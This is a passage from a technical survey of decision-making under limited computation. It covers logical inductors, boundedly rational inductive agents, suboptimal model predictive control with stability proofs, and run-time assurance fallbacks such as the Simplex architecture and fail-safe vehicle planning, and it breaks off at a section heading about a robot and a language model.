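- The probability of each sentence settles down. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy and resell one share each time, for a profit of at least 20 cents.
- In the limit, the probabilities obey the ordinary laws. Provable sentences get probability 1 and refutable ones get 0.
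- The agent learns patterns before the proofs arrive. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the probability of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long its proof is.
- If the decimal digits of π are really unpredictable for a reasoner with the agent's computing time, the probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

Without computing the digit, the agent therefore ends up with the belief about π that seemed sensible at the start. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to reason about. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

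### Agents that test promises

Probabilities alone are not enough to determine what an agent should do, because the value of an option may depend on the agent's own choice. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which option A is worth 0.5, and option B is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this same problem and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice in advance. If it knew it would choose A, B would be worth 1, so it would choose B. If it knew it would choose B, B would be worth 0, so it would choose A. No agent can both know its choice in advance and pick the option it knows to be better in this problem.

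Their alternative, the *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, does not need to know what reward the options it rejects would have given. In each round t, it chooses an option, states an estimate e_t of its reward, and receives the actual reward r_t, with both numbers between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward p_t. The list might contain every hypothesis that a program can compute within a certain time.

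A BRIA has to meet two conditions. The first, *no overestimation*, is that its estimates are not too high on average in the long run:

(1/T) × sum of (e_t − r_t) over the first T rounds has an upper limit of at most 0 as T grows

The second, *coverage*, applies to each hypothesis on the list. Either the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in only finitely many rounds, or the agent has tested it and found it wanting. A test is a round in which the agent chooses the option that the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is

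sum of (r_t − p_t) over the test rounds so far

and it must go to minus infinity over the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. The agent therefore has to test a hypothesis infinitely often only if it keeps promising more than the agent expects to earn.

Each condition is weak without the other. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses. Coverage rules out such low estimates if one hypothesis recommends taking the sure 0.6 and predicts a reward of 0.6. That prediction is always correct, so the hypothesis's record is never negative, and the agent must estimate at least 0.6 in all but finitely many rounds. The first condition then requires the agent to earn that much on average.

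### An auction between two hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its entire wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, and every hypothesis gets a small allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks toward zero on average, but each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so a hypothesis with a bad record can always afford another test eventually.

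Suppose that in every round the agent can take either a new distant digit of π or a sure 0.6. An optimistic hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.9, and a cautious one recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. Both start with a wealth of 1 and get an allowance of 0.2/t after round t. If the digits in the rounds when the agent bets on them are 0, 1 and 0, the auctions go as follows:

| Round | Optimist's bid | Cautious bid | Agent takes | Reward | Optimist's wealth afterwards |
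|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Digit | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 to 7 | 0.30, rising to 0.59 | 0.60 | Sure option | 0.60 each | 0.62 after round 7 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.60 | Digit | 1 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Digit | 0 | 0.15 |
| 10 to 91 | 0.15, rising to just under 0.60 | 0.60 | Sure option | 0.60 each | Just over 0.60 after round 91 |

The optimist's fourth test comes in round 92. By then its record is (0 − 0.9) + (1 − 0.9) + (0 − 0.9) = −1.7, and if the digits keep averaging 0.5, each further test will lower that record by an average of 0.4. The agent has earned 0.591 per round, close to the 0.6 it could have had, and has overestimated its reward by 0.016 per round.

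Holding the auction takes the agent slightly more computing time than the hypotheses take, and no BRIA can avoid this. If the agent ran within the hypotheses' time limit, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis.

### What such an agent is certain to learn

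Two theorems extend the reasoning about the sure 0.6. If a fast program can find an option in every round that yields a reward of at least L_t, then a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of L_t. The same holds for options with random rewards if a fast program can compute their means. The rewards may also be deterministic, like the digits of π, provided that no method the agent has time to run can select rounds in which their average differs from the stated mean. In the problem where B yields a reward only if the agent chooses A, a BRIA learns to take A and earn 0.5.

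Low regret can require the opposite of what these theorems require. Suppose the environment can predict an agent that chooses the first of two options with probability p. The first option pays 0.25 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always chooses the first earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses the second earns 0.25 and has no regret. A BRIA learns to earn at least 0.75. Oesterheld and colleagues count this in favor of their criterion, though philosophers disagree about which choice is rational when the environment predicts the agent.

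The result for games, called a folk theorem, is more permissive. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.67, mutual defection gives each 0.33, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 while the other gets 0. Each player can secure at least 0.33 by defecting. By this theorem, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can secure on their own, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, in the long run, every BRIA whose list includes the simplest hypotheses earns at least what it can secure on its own.

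In the proof, the two agents cooperate in nearly every round, and each estimates a reward of, say, 0.5. Each agent does test a hypothesis that recommends defection and predicts more than 0.5, but only in rare rounds when the other agent also defects. Defection earns 0.33 in each test, so the hypothesis's record worsens. The agents thus have evidence for rejecting defection, although it would have earned 1 in any round in which the other agent cooperated.

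The theorem also allows a pair in which one player exploits the other in 40% of rounds and cooperates in the rest, so they average about 0.80 and 0.40. A designer who wants two agents to cooperate fairly therefore has to require that separately.

### Any finite record is acceptable

Both criteria have a serious defect as requirements. Like calculative rationality, they are liveness properties, so no finite test can show that an agent violates them. An agent can choose the worst option for a million rounds, start the auction in the next one, and still be a BRIA. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise prove that a logical inductor remains one however its prices are changed on finitely many days.

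No program can compute how long to wait for a logical inductor's probabilities to settle. Suppose one could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's probability stays within that margin of its final value. It could then be used to decide whether any sentence is provable, by searching for a proof while watching for a probability that, after the computed day, is too far below 1 for its final value to be 1. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, Garrabrant and colleagues show that its final probability is below 1, so the second check eventually succeeds. But no program can decide provability in ordinary arithmetic.

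How long a BRIA takes to find a better option depends on details that the criterion leaves open. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest an allowance of 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. Suppose hypothesis 10 would earn 0.9 in every round, but another hypothesis reliably bids and earns 0.6. Hypothesis 10 cannot win until its allowance adds up to 0.6, which takes about 10^26 rounds. With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), it takes fewer than 1,000. The larger allowance also weakens the limit on overestimation, from about 0.012 per round after 1,000 rounds to about 0.10. Both auctions produce BRIAs, so the criterion gives a designer no reason to prefer the faster one.

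Suppose the agent with three procedures is a BRIA that faces a long series of deadlines, and its hypotheses are the possible lists of procedures. It will eventually average at least 0.25, the score of the best list. The Hedge algorithm guarantees an average within 0.01 of that score after a specific number of rounds. The BRIA criterion gives no such number, and it doesn't constrain what the agent does at the next deadline.

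Oesterheld and colleagues write that a theory of how best to spend ten hours on a particular computer, or of what odds to offer on an unproved conjecture, "cannot exist". They instead require only that an agent learn to decide well in the limit. This weaker requirement lets them construct such an agent for any list of hypotheses that a program can enumerate, whereas finding a bounded-optimal program is usually hard.

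### Are the limits worth knowing?

Participants in an online discussion, *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, disagreed about whether a criterion of this kind is useful. One critic compared it to an exponential-time algorithm for a problem that has no fast one. The critic argued that an asymptotic guarantee is encouraging when good finite behavior usually comes with it, and that nothing suggests it does here. A defender replied that the algorithm was meant to prove that a computable reasoner can have all these properties at once, not to be practical. The defender added that theorists often prove something is possible long before anyone finds an efficient way to do it.

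That defense is convincing for the criterion as a definition of ideal bounded reasoning, but it does not help someone who has to accept or reject a particular agent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical inductors sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need.

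The same discussion contains a partial repair, which is to limit how much the agent can lose instead of when it stops losing. No single deadline can work for all traders, because for any hard fact, some trader has it built in and can profit on the day the agent is most wrong about it. But the existing algorithm already caps each trader's total gain at a multiple that depends on its starting wealth. Similarly, total overestimation in the BRIA auction after any number of rounds cannot exceed the wealth and allowance handed out so far. An auditor could check this after 100 rounds. But the check covers only overestimation, so an agent that expects little and earns little would pass.

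### Versions with a budget

In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) has the designer fix a limit on computing time and consider only programs that keep within it. The best of these is the one whose probabilities get the best average score on a stated distribution of questions. One common score is the squared error. On unpredictable binary digits, a program that always answers 0.5 has an average error of 0.25, and one that always answers 0.9 has an average error of 0.41. This standard is close to bounded optimality applied to beliefs, and it shares the weakness that someone has to choose the distribution. MacFie adds that a program can't be judged on a single question, since it might have the right answer built in.

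Another way to vary the budget is to change the class of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time mainly for convenience. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, using a polynomial-time inductor's prices only on certain days, spaced further and further apart, gives an inductor that exponential-time traders cannot exploit. This guarantee still applies only in the limit. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) takes a different approach to unproved statements. A logical inductor relies on whichever methods have predicted well so far, while a heuristic estimator would estimate each quantity from arguments about that quantity, for example by treating two expressions as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

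Explicit dates are possible in narrower settings. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies two agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and give some prior probability α to being identical. Let m_k be the probability that their alternative hypothesis gives to k rounds of mutual defection. The agents defect until the first k for which

α > m_k / (1 + m_k)

and cooperate from then on. With α = 0.1, the switch comes once m_k falls below 0.111. If it never falls that far, the switch never comes.

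In other cases, researchers know that a finite budget is enough but not how large it must be. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot that search only proofs of up to k symbols cooperate if k is large enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit k for a specific proof system as an open problem. A good bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget", which an engineer could compare with the time available.

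## Stability without optimality in control

A computation budget is easier to find when an agent repeatedly solves nearly the same problem, because it can start from its last answer. Such problems are common in control engineering. A drone's controller, for example, measures the drone's position many times a second, and each position differs only slightly from the one before. Engineers often require the controller to be stable, so that the drone reaches its target and stays there, and to respect limits such as the motors' maximum thrust, but not to find the best move.

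### A new plan at every step

In *model predictive control*, the controller measures the state and uses a model to look for the short sequence of moves with the lowest predicted cost. It applies only the first move, measures again and makes a new plan. The horizon is the number of moves in each plan.

The solver has to finish within the sampling period, the time between two measurements. This may not be feasible if the computer is slow or the sampling is fast (Liao-McPherson, Skibik and colleagues, 2020, *An Analysis of Closed-Loop Stability for Linear Model Predictive Control*). Many controllers therefore stop the solver early and use the plan it has reached. One popular version, the *real-time iteration scheme*, runs a single iteration per step. Engineers have used it on cranes, race cars and wind turbines. However, Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky (2019) point out in *Time Distributed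 Optimization for Model Predictive Control* that earlier stability proofs for it covered only problems without limits on states or moves.

A short plan can respect every limit and still lead into a trap. Consider a system whose state is a single number x, which changes at each step to

x' = 2x + u

where u is the controller's move. The target is 0, and without control the state doubles every time. Suppose moves must lie between −2 and 2, and the state may never exceed 3. From x = 1.2, the controller could plan to do nothing and then apply −2. The states would be 2.4 and 2.8, so the plan is permitted. But from 2.4, even two moves of −2 lead to 2.8 and then 3.6. After the first move, no permitted two-step plan exists.

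A controller with *recursive feasibility* avoids this because, if a permitted plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. The simplest way to ensure recursive feasibility is to require every plan to end at the target, where the controller can hold the system.

### Why a permitted plan is enough

In 1999 Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings showed that plans of this kind can make a system stable even when the plans are not optimal. They summarized the result as "feasibility implies stability".

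Suppose every plan has two moves and must end at 0, and its cost is the sum of the squares of its states and moves. From x = 1, the plan (−1, −2) leads to 1 and then to 0, so it costs

1² + (−1)² + 1² + (−2)² = 7

The best plan, (−5/3, −2/3), costs 4.33. But suppose the solver runs out of time before finding it, and the controller applies −1. The state is 1 again. The controller can then drop the move it has made, keep the −2, and append a move of 0, which holds the system at the target. This shifted plan, (−2, 0), requires no optimization and costs 5. The cost has fallen by 2, which is the cost of the step just taken, 1² + (−1)².

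When the solver has time to search for a better plan, the controller accepts a new one only if it is permitted and its cost is no higher than the shifted plan's. For example, (−1.5, −1) would qualify because its cost is 4.5.

The same argument works when plans don't end exactly at the target. They may end anywhere in a *terminal set*, in which a known rule keeps the system within its limits and brings it to the target. The cost of a plan then includes an estimate F of the cost of everything after its last move. Shifting the plan changes its cost as follows:

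new cost = old cost − cost of the step taken + (cost of the appended step + change in F)

The designer chooses F so that each step under the known rule lowers it by at least that step's cost. The part in brackets is then never positive, so the total falls by at least the cost of the step taken.

Costs can't fall below zero, so the steps must become cheaper and cheaper. Every step away from the target costs something, so the state must approach the target. (To keep a system that starts near the target from first straying far away, the first plan must also be cheap whenever the state is close.) The argument never uses optimality. It also shows that the controller's total cost is at most the cost of its first plan, however little the solver achieves afterwards:

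| Controller, starting from x = 1 | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Follows (−1, −2) without any further optimization | 7 |
| Applies −1, then finds and follows (−1.5, −1) | 6.5 |
| Finds the best two-step plan at every step | 4.25 |
| Best possible, with no limit on the horizon | 4.24 |
| Adopts (−1, −2) afresh at every step | Grows forever |

The controller in the last row always has a permitted plan that reaches 0 in two steps, but the plan's first move always returns the state to 1, so the state never reaches 0. The condition on cost prevents this. At the second step, the plan (−1, −2) has a cost of 7 and the shifted plan has a cost of 5, so the controller must reject (−1, −2).

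Eventually reaching the target is a liveness property, but the condition on cost is a safety property, so a program can enforce that condition by checking each new plan.

Feller and Ebenbauer (2016) design a solver around this argument in *A stabilizing iteration scheme for model predictive control*. During each step, their controller predicts the next state, shifts the old plan, and improves it with as many iterations as time allows. Each iteration can only lower the cost, so the system is stable even with one iteration per step. Their method replaces hard limits with penalties that rise steeply near a limit but stay finite beyond it. Every plan is then permitted, so the solver doesn't have to search for a permitted one, but the system can exceed its limits slightly. They prove that the excess can be made as small as desired, or zero, for suitable starting states. Liao-McPherson and colleagues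 object that a real motor can't exceed its maximum thrust, so the stability proof may not apply when a plan requires more thrust than that.

### Treating the solver as part of the system

Stability can also be proved without comparing the costs of plans. The controller keeps a running estimate of the best plan and improves it with a fixed number of solver iterations, n, at each step. The solver's error affects the state, and as the state moves, the best plan changes, which introduces new error. Liao-McPherson and colleagues prove that for a broad class of systems, a finite n is enough for stability if the system starts close enough to its target and the first estimate is accurate enough.

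Their general proof doesn't give a value for n. Karapetyan, Balta and colleagues (2023), in *On the Finite-Time Behavior of Suboptimal Linear Model Predictive Control*, use an explicit bound for linear systems with limits on the moves but not on the states. Let s measure how far the state is from the target and d how far the estimated plan is from the best one. From one step to the next,

new s ≤ β × s + σ × d

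new d ≤ η^n × (κ × s + ω × d)

The number β is below 1 and describes how fast exact control would bring the state to the target. The number η is also below 1 and describes how much of the solver's error remains after one iteration. The other constants describe how strongly s and d affect each other. Both quantities shrink to zero if

n > log[(1 − β) / (σκ + ω(1 − β))] / log η

For example, if β = 0.8, σ = κ = 1 and ω = 2, the solver must reduce its error by more than a factor of 7 at each step. With η = 0.9 this takes 19 iterations, and with η = 0.99 it takes 194.

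For a standard gradient method, η depends on the *condition number* of the optimization problem, which measures how unevenly the cost function responds to changes in different directions. A tenfold reduction in the error takes 12 iterations if the condition number is 10 and 116 if it is 100. Designers can therefore achieve stability by rescaling the problem as well as by adding iterations. Liao-McPherson and colleagues show that changing the weights in the cost function or shortening the horizon can also help.

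They also analyze an accelerated gradient method, which is usually faster on badly conditioned problems but riskier to interrupt. With a condition number of 100, their bound doesn't guarantee an estimate better than the starting guess until after 45 iterations, whereas the plain method improves the estimate with every iteration.

The iteration bound can be far higher than necessary. In *Closed-Loop Finite-Time Analysis of Suboptimal Online Control* (Karapetyan, Balta and colleagues, 2023), the bound for balancing a simulated pendulum is 849 iterations per step, but the pendulum stayed stable with 6, which remove only about 8% of the solver's error at each step. A designer who needs a proof of stability would need a computer about 140 times as fast as 6 iterations require, or would have to prove that fewer iterations are enough.

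### What early stopping costs

A stable controller may still waste fuel or take a long time to reach its target. Karapetyan and colleagues measure this inefficiency as the total cost of the controller that stops early minus the total cost of a benchmark controller, such as one that solves every problem exactly. This is a form of policy regret, because each controller's cost is calculated over the states that its own actions lead to.

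For a benchmark that doesn't change over time, their bound has the form

extra cost ≤ C × η^n / (1 − η^n) × (error of the first guess + path length)

where C is a constant and the path length is the total distance the state travels. The bound goes to zero as the number of iterations grows. If the controller is stable, the path length is finite, so the extra cost stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. The controller can also measure the path length as it goes, without knowing what the benchmark would have done.

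Karapetyan and colleagues can prove the bound because they assume that the benchmark recovers from disturbances, which rules out traps. Under this assumption, the benchmark's paths from different starting states converge exponentially, so the effect of an early mistake fades.

On the pendulum, raising the number of iterations from 6 to 40 took 3.6 times as much computing time and cut the actual extra cost by a factor of 8.7. The part of the bound that depends on n fell by a factor of 9.3, so it predicted the improvement well. The constant C is far too large for the bound to predict the extra cost itself. A designer can use the bound to decide whether more iterations are worthwhile, but not to guarantee a user's fuel bill.

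A controller can also change how it divides computing time between iterations and the horizon. In the earlier paper by Karapetyan and colleagues, the controller shortens its horizon as the system approaches its target, where long plans matter less. In one simulation, the horizon shrank from 15 moves to 10, then 8, then 2. The controller used less computing time than one with a fixed horizon and had a slightly lower cost. The researchers shortened the horizon sooner than their theory allows because they found its conditions too cautious.

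### Slowing down the target

A sudden change of target can leave the old plan far from the new best one, so the solver needs many iterations just when time is short. Van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Suboptimal Model Predictive Control with a Computation Governor*, avoid this by moving the target gradually:

new target = old target + k × (desired target − old target)

At each step, the *computation governor* moves the target by an amount set by k, a number between 0 and 1. It chooses the largest k that keeps the solver's starting guess close enough to the new best plan. If no such k exists, it leaves the target where it is until the next step.

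The controller also tightens every limit by a small margin and stops the solver once its error is smaller than the margin. An unfinished plan may then violate the tightened limits but not the real ones. Van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky prove recursive feasibility and stability under conditions on the margin and the model. They also prove that the governor's target reaches the desired target if the desired target stays fixed. This holds because a small move is always possible after a long enough wait.

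They tested the governor on a simulated mass that had to stop close to a position limit:

| Method | Average iterations per step | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Governor, solver stopped early | 311 | 6.10 s |
| Original target, solved exactly | 550 | 7.64 s |
| Governor's targets, solved exactly | 1,380 | 19.14 s |

The governor cut iterations by 43% but computing time by only 20%, partly because choosing the target also takes time. Gradual targets were worthwhile only with early stopping, since solving for them exactly took the longest. These figures are averages, and a designer would still need a worst-case execution time to choose the sampling period.

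### Doing the hard part in advance

Explicit model predictive control calculates the best move for every state beforehand and stores the results in a table, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Safe-by-Design* (Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis, 2025) instead calculates two polynomials in advance, one that approximates the cost of reaching the target from each state and one that describes a safety envelope the system can always stay inside.

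At each moment, the controller considers only moves that keep the system inside the envelope and picks the one with the lowest sum of immediate cost and the rate at which the move changes the approximate future cost. For many systems, including satellites, this is a small convex problem, so theorists can bound the number of iterations in advance. If the polynomials satisfy the same kind of condition as the terminal set and F, the method is recursively feasible and stable.

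Olucak and colleagues simulated three large turns of a satellite similar to the Hubble telescope, with a new move due every 100 milliseconds:

| Controller | Average time per move | Longest time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model predictive control | 1,009 ms | 11,842 ms | 89.8 |
| Real-time iteration | 51 ms | 586 ms | 89.8 |
| One-step plans with the polynomials | 3.8 ms | 11.8 ms | 88.8 |
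| The new method | 0.003 ms | 0.02 ms | 88.8 |
| Fixed rule, no optimization | – | – | 145.7 |

The new method was more than 300,000 times as fast as full optimization and about 17,000 times as fast as real-time iteration. It also performed slightly better, because its approximation of future cost covers time beyond the horizon of the other two. As the third row shows, replacing long plans with the polynomials made the controller about 270 times as fast. Making the remaining problem convex accounts for the rest of the speedup.

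The fixed rule, a by-product of the advance calculation, is stable and safe, but its cost is 64% higher than the new method's. Requiring only stability and safety would therefore not distinguish between them.

The advance calculation took 72 seconds, compared with 16 for the standard methods. The simulations ran on a desktop computer, which is much faster than satellite processors, and the simulated satellite's behavior matched the controller's model exactly.

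### When the old plan no longer works

The argument from shifted plans requires a permitted plan to start from, and at the first step there is no old plan to shift. In the example with moves between −2 and 2, a two-step plan that ends at 0 exists only from states up to 1.5, and a three-step plan only from states up to 1.75. From 2 upward no plan of any length exists, because even a move of −2 can't lower the state. The solver may need a long time to find the first plan or show that none exists, so it is best to run this search before the system starts moving.

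If the controller's model is inaccurate, a plan that was permitted when the controller made it may not be permitted later. Suppose the state actually changes from x to 2.1x + u. A move of −1 from x = 1 then leads to 1.1 instead of the predicted 1. According to the controller's model, the shifted plan (−2, 0) now leads to 0.2 and then 0.4, so it no longer ends at the target. The controller needs a new plan, and the proof no longer guarantees that one exists.

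One remedy is to plan for an imaginary copy of the system without disturbances, and to keep the real system close to the copy with a simple correction. Suppose the model is wrong by at most 0.1 per step, and the correction is −2 times the gap between the real state and the copy. The correction cancels the system's doubling of the gap, so the gap never exceeds 0.1. But the correction can use up to 0.2 of the available move, leaving only 1.8 for the plan. This rules out the plan (−1, −2), and two-step plans exist only from states up to 1.35. The guarantee still depends on the model's error staying within 0.1.

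The terminal set can be the hardest part to supply. In the example, the target alone can serve as the terminal set. The satellite's polynomials are valid for only one final orientation, so a telescope that observes many stars would need a terminal set for each, or a way to adapt one. Van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky solve two small linear problems to calculate a new terminal set whenever the governor moves the target.

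For tasks with deadlines, the terminal set must also reflect what the agent has already done. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows*, study an inspection robot that must visit stations within time windows and stay long enough to take a measurement. Their terminal set depends on the remaining visits, because a robot that still has to make a visit has fewer safe options than one at the same place and time that has already made it. In one simulation, a ten-step plan ended at step 16 with one visit left. The controller could accept the plan because it had already verified a way to finish that visit by step 22, exactly on its deadline.

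Sun and colleagues prove that the robot meets every deadline if it starts with a verified plan, its margins for disturbances are large enough, and a verified extra step is always available at the end of a plan. The proof again shifts the old plan and appends a step, and the controller stores the result as a backup. The proof guarantees this backup but doesn't guarantee that the solver will find a new plan. If a proposed action fails its checks or comes too late, the controller uses a stored action.

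For a quadrotor drone inspecting one station, their method took 18 milliseconds to precompute the safe options for every situation, compared with 41 for the fastest alternative. Verifying the drone's possible movements took another 623 milliseconds with either method, so the total fell by only about 3%. When only one starting situation had to be covered, the alternative was faster, taking 1.5 milliseconds compared with 18.

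In simulated patrols of two stations, the drone met all its deadlines in all 12 runs with the full method and in all 12 with a filter that checked only safety. The full method kept a provable guarantee of completion throughout all eight runs that began with one, while the safety filter kept it throughout three of the eight.

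## Fallback plans for when the answer does not arrive

When a new plan comes too late, the inspection drone's controller uses an action it stored earlier. The proof that this works depends on how the controller makes its plans. Many agents rely on programs that nobody can analyze so closely, such as neural networks and language models. A designer can still require such an agent to stay safe, and can meet that requirement by pairing the program with a fallback that takes over while it can still keep the agent safe.

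*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a fallback system saved a student F-16 pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out during a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

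### Switching while recovery is still possible

The *Simplex architecture*, from the 1990s, has three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system. It can be a neural network, a complicated optimizer or a human pilot, and nobody has to verify it. A safe controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A switch checks each action the high-performance controller proposes and hands control to the safe controller when necessary.

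The switch cannot wait until the system is about to leave its safety envelope. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still inside the envelope, but no action can prevent the crash. The switch therefore uses a smaller set, the *recoverable set*, which contains the states from which the safe controller can keep the system inside the envelope forever. A car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, is in this set if

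v² / (2a) ≤ d

The left side is the car's stopping distance. At 20 meters per second, with braking of 8 meters per second squared, it is 25 meters.

Before each step, the switch predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state is in the recoverable set, the action goes ahead. If not, the safe controller acts. Suppose the switch checks the car every 0.1 seconds and the high-performance controller always proposes to continue at 20 meters per second. When the car is 28 meters from the wall, the switch permits another step because the car could still stop from 26 meters. The next step would bring it to 24 meters, too close to stop in time, so the safe controller brakes at 26 meters and the car stops 1 meter from the wall.

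By induction, a system that starts in the recoverable set never leaves it. Suppose the system is in the set now. If the switch permits the proposed action, the next state is in the set, because the switch has checked it. If the safe controller acts instead, the next state is also in the set, because the safe controller can keep the system safe from there by continuing to act. The same argument applies at every later step. It holds whatever the high-performance controller proposes, and even if it proposes nothing, so neither a bad answer nor a late one can take the system out of the set.

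The switch also needs a rule for when to hand control back. Switching rapidly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the safe controller in charge for a minimum time.

Engineers can usually verify only part of the recoverable set, which makes the switch intervene earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 meter of its path. The method calculates separate sets for different path curvatures in advance and combines the relevant ones while the robot is driving. The advance calculation took about 100 minutes for each version of the safe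 controller. The check on the robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

The induction is only as reliable as the model that predicts the next state. In simulations using the proof's model, looking one step ahead kept the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs, despite deliberate steering faults. With the same one-step lookahead, the physical robot strayed by as much as 11.4 meters. The model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking ten steps ahead still led to three violations, and only looking 15 steps ahead kept the robot within its limit in every test on circular paths. The 15-step figure came from trial and error, so the proof no longer covers the physical robot.

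### Checking each fallback at run time

For complicated systems, engineers may be unable to verify a safe controller at all. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to do so by checking individual fallback plans while the system is running. Each step goes as follows:

1. The high-performance controller proposes one command.
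2. A backup controller proposes a sequence of commands to follow it.
3. A decision module simulates the whole sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the system stays safe throughout and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever.
4. If the module accepts the sequence, it stores it and executes the first command. Otherwise it executes the next command of the sequence it stored earlier.

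The system needs one safe sequence to start with, such as staying parked. After that, the module always has a safe sequence. It replaces a sequence only with another that has passed the check, and the rest of a safe sequence is still safe after its first command is executed. The argument is similar to the one for recursive feasibility, but it applies to controllers of any design. The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers return a wrong answer or none at all.

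Mehmood and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, 12 robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. The module rejected proposals ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

The second simulation involved groups of F-16 aircraft flying toward the center of a circle. The backup controller used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had designed that system with two aircraft in mind, and its response to larger groups was sometimes wrong. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart:

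| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, with run-time checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but the neural networks on their own sent the aircraft on much longer detours. The run-time checks let the aircraft fly almost straight and intervened only as much as the 1,500-foot limit required. With 15 aircraft, the flight paths formed what looked like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

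These checks take time. On a laptop, the simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating 15 aircraft one after another would run less than four times faster than real time. The two seconds between decisions would then cover only about seven seconds of flight, and a longer backup plan would need a faster computer or several processors. If a check doesn't finish in time, the module drops it and continues with the stored sequence, so a slow computer reduces the aircraft's efficiency but not its safety. Jäger and colleagues still prefer to do most of the work in advance for small onboard computers, because run-time proofs may often miss their deadline on them.

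### New plans that include a way out

A self-driving car's planner normally assumes that other road users will do whatever is most likely, which gives a smooth ride but may cause a crash if someone brakes unexpectedly. Checking a plan against everything they could legally do would be safer, but the area they might occupy grows so quickly the further ahead the planner looks that few long plans would pass.

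Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, solve this by verifying only the first part of the intended plan, together with an emergency maneuver that follows it. The maneuver must avoid collisions whatever legal movements other road users make, and it must end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place. It begins at the *time-to-react*, the latest moment at which the car can leave its intended plan and still be guaranteed to avoid a collision.

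The car adopts a new plan only if both parts pass. Otherwise it keeps the old plan, including the old emergency maneuver. Suppose a car wants to overtake and has verified two seconds of its plan, followed by braking. A second later, the other vehicle has moved on and its future path is less uncertain. The car may now be able to verify the next part of the overtaking plan, with a later braking maneuver. If it can't, it still has one second to find another plan before it brakes. As long as new plans pass in time, the car never carries out an emergency maneuver.

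Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW and on recordings of dense city traffic. They conclude that it could drastically reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious.

The time needed to verify a plan depends on how many road users are nearby. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that a busy intersection may contain anything from a few to more than 100, so they make the check an anytime algorithm. It first assumes that others can change speed and direction instantly, up to a maximum speed. A cyclist with a maximum speed of 10 meters per second could be anywhere within 17 meters after 1.7 seconds. If this rough estimate rules out a collision, the plan passes immediately.

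If not, the algorithm adds a model with limited acceleration, and then one in which road users stay in their lanes. Each model gives a region that must contain the cyclist, provided its assumptions hold, so the cyclist must be where the regions overlap. Adding a model can only shrink this overlap. Interrupting the algorithm early may therefore cause the car to reject a safe plan, but not to accept a dangerous one.

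### A robot that keeps moving while a language model thinks

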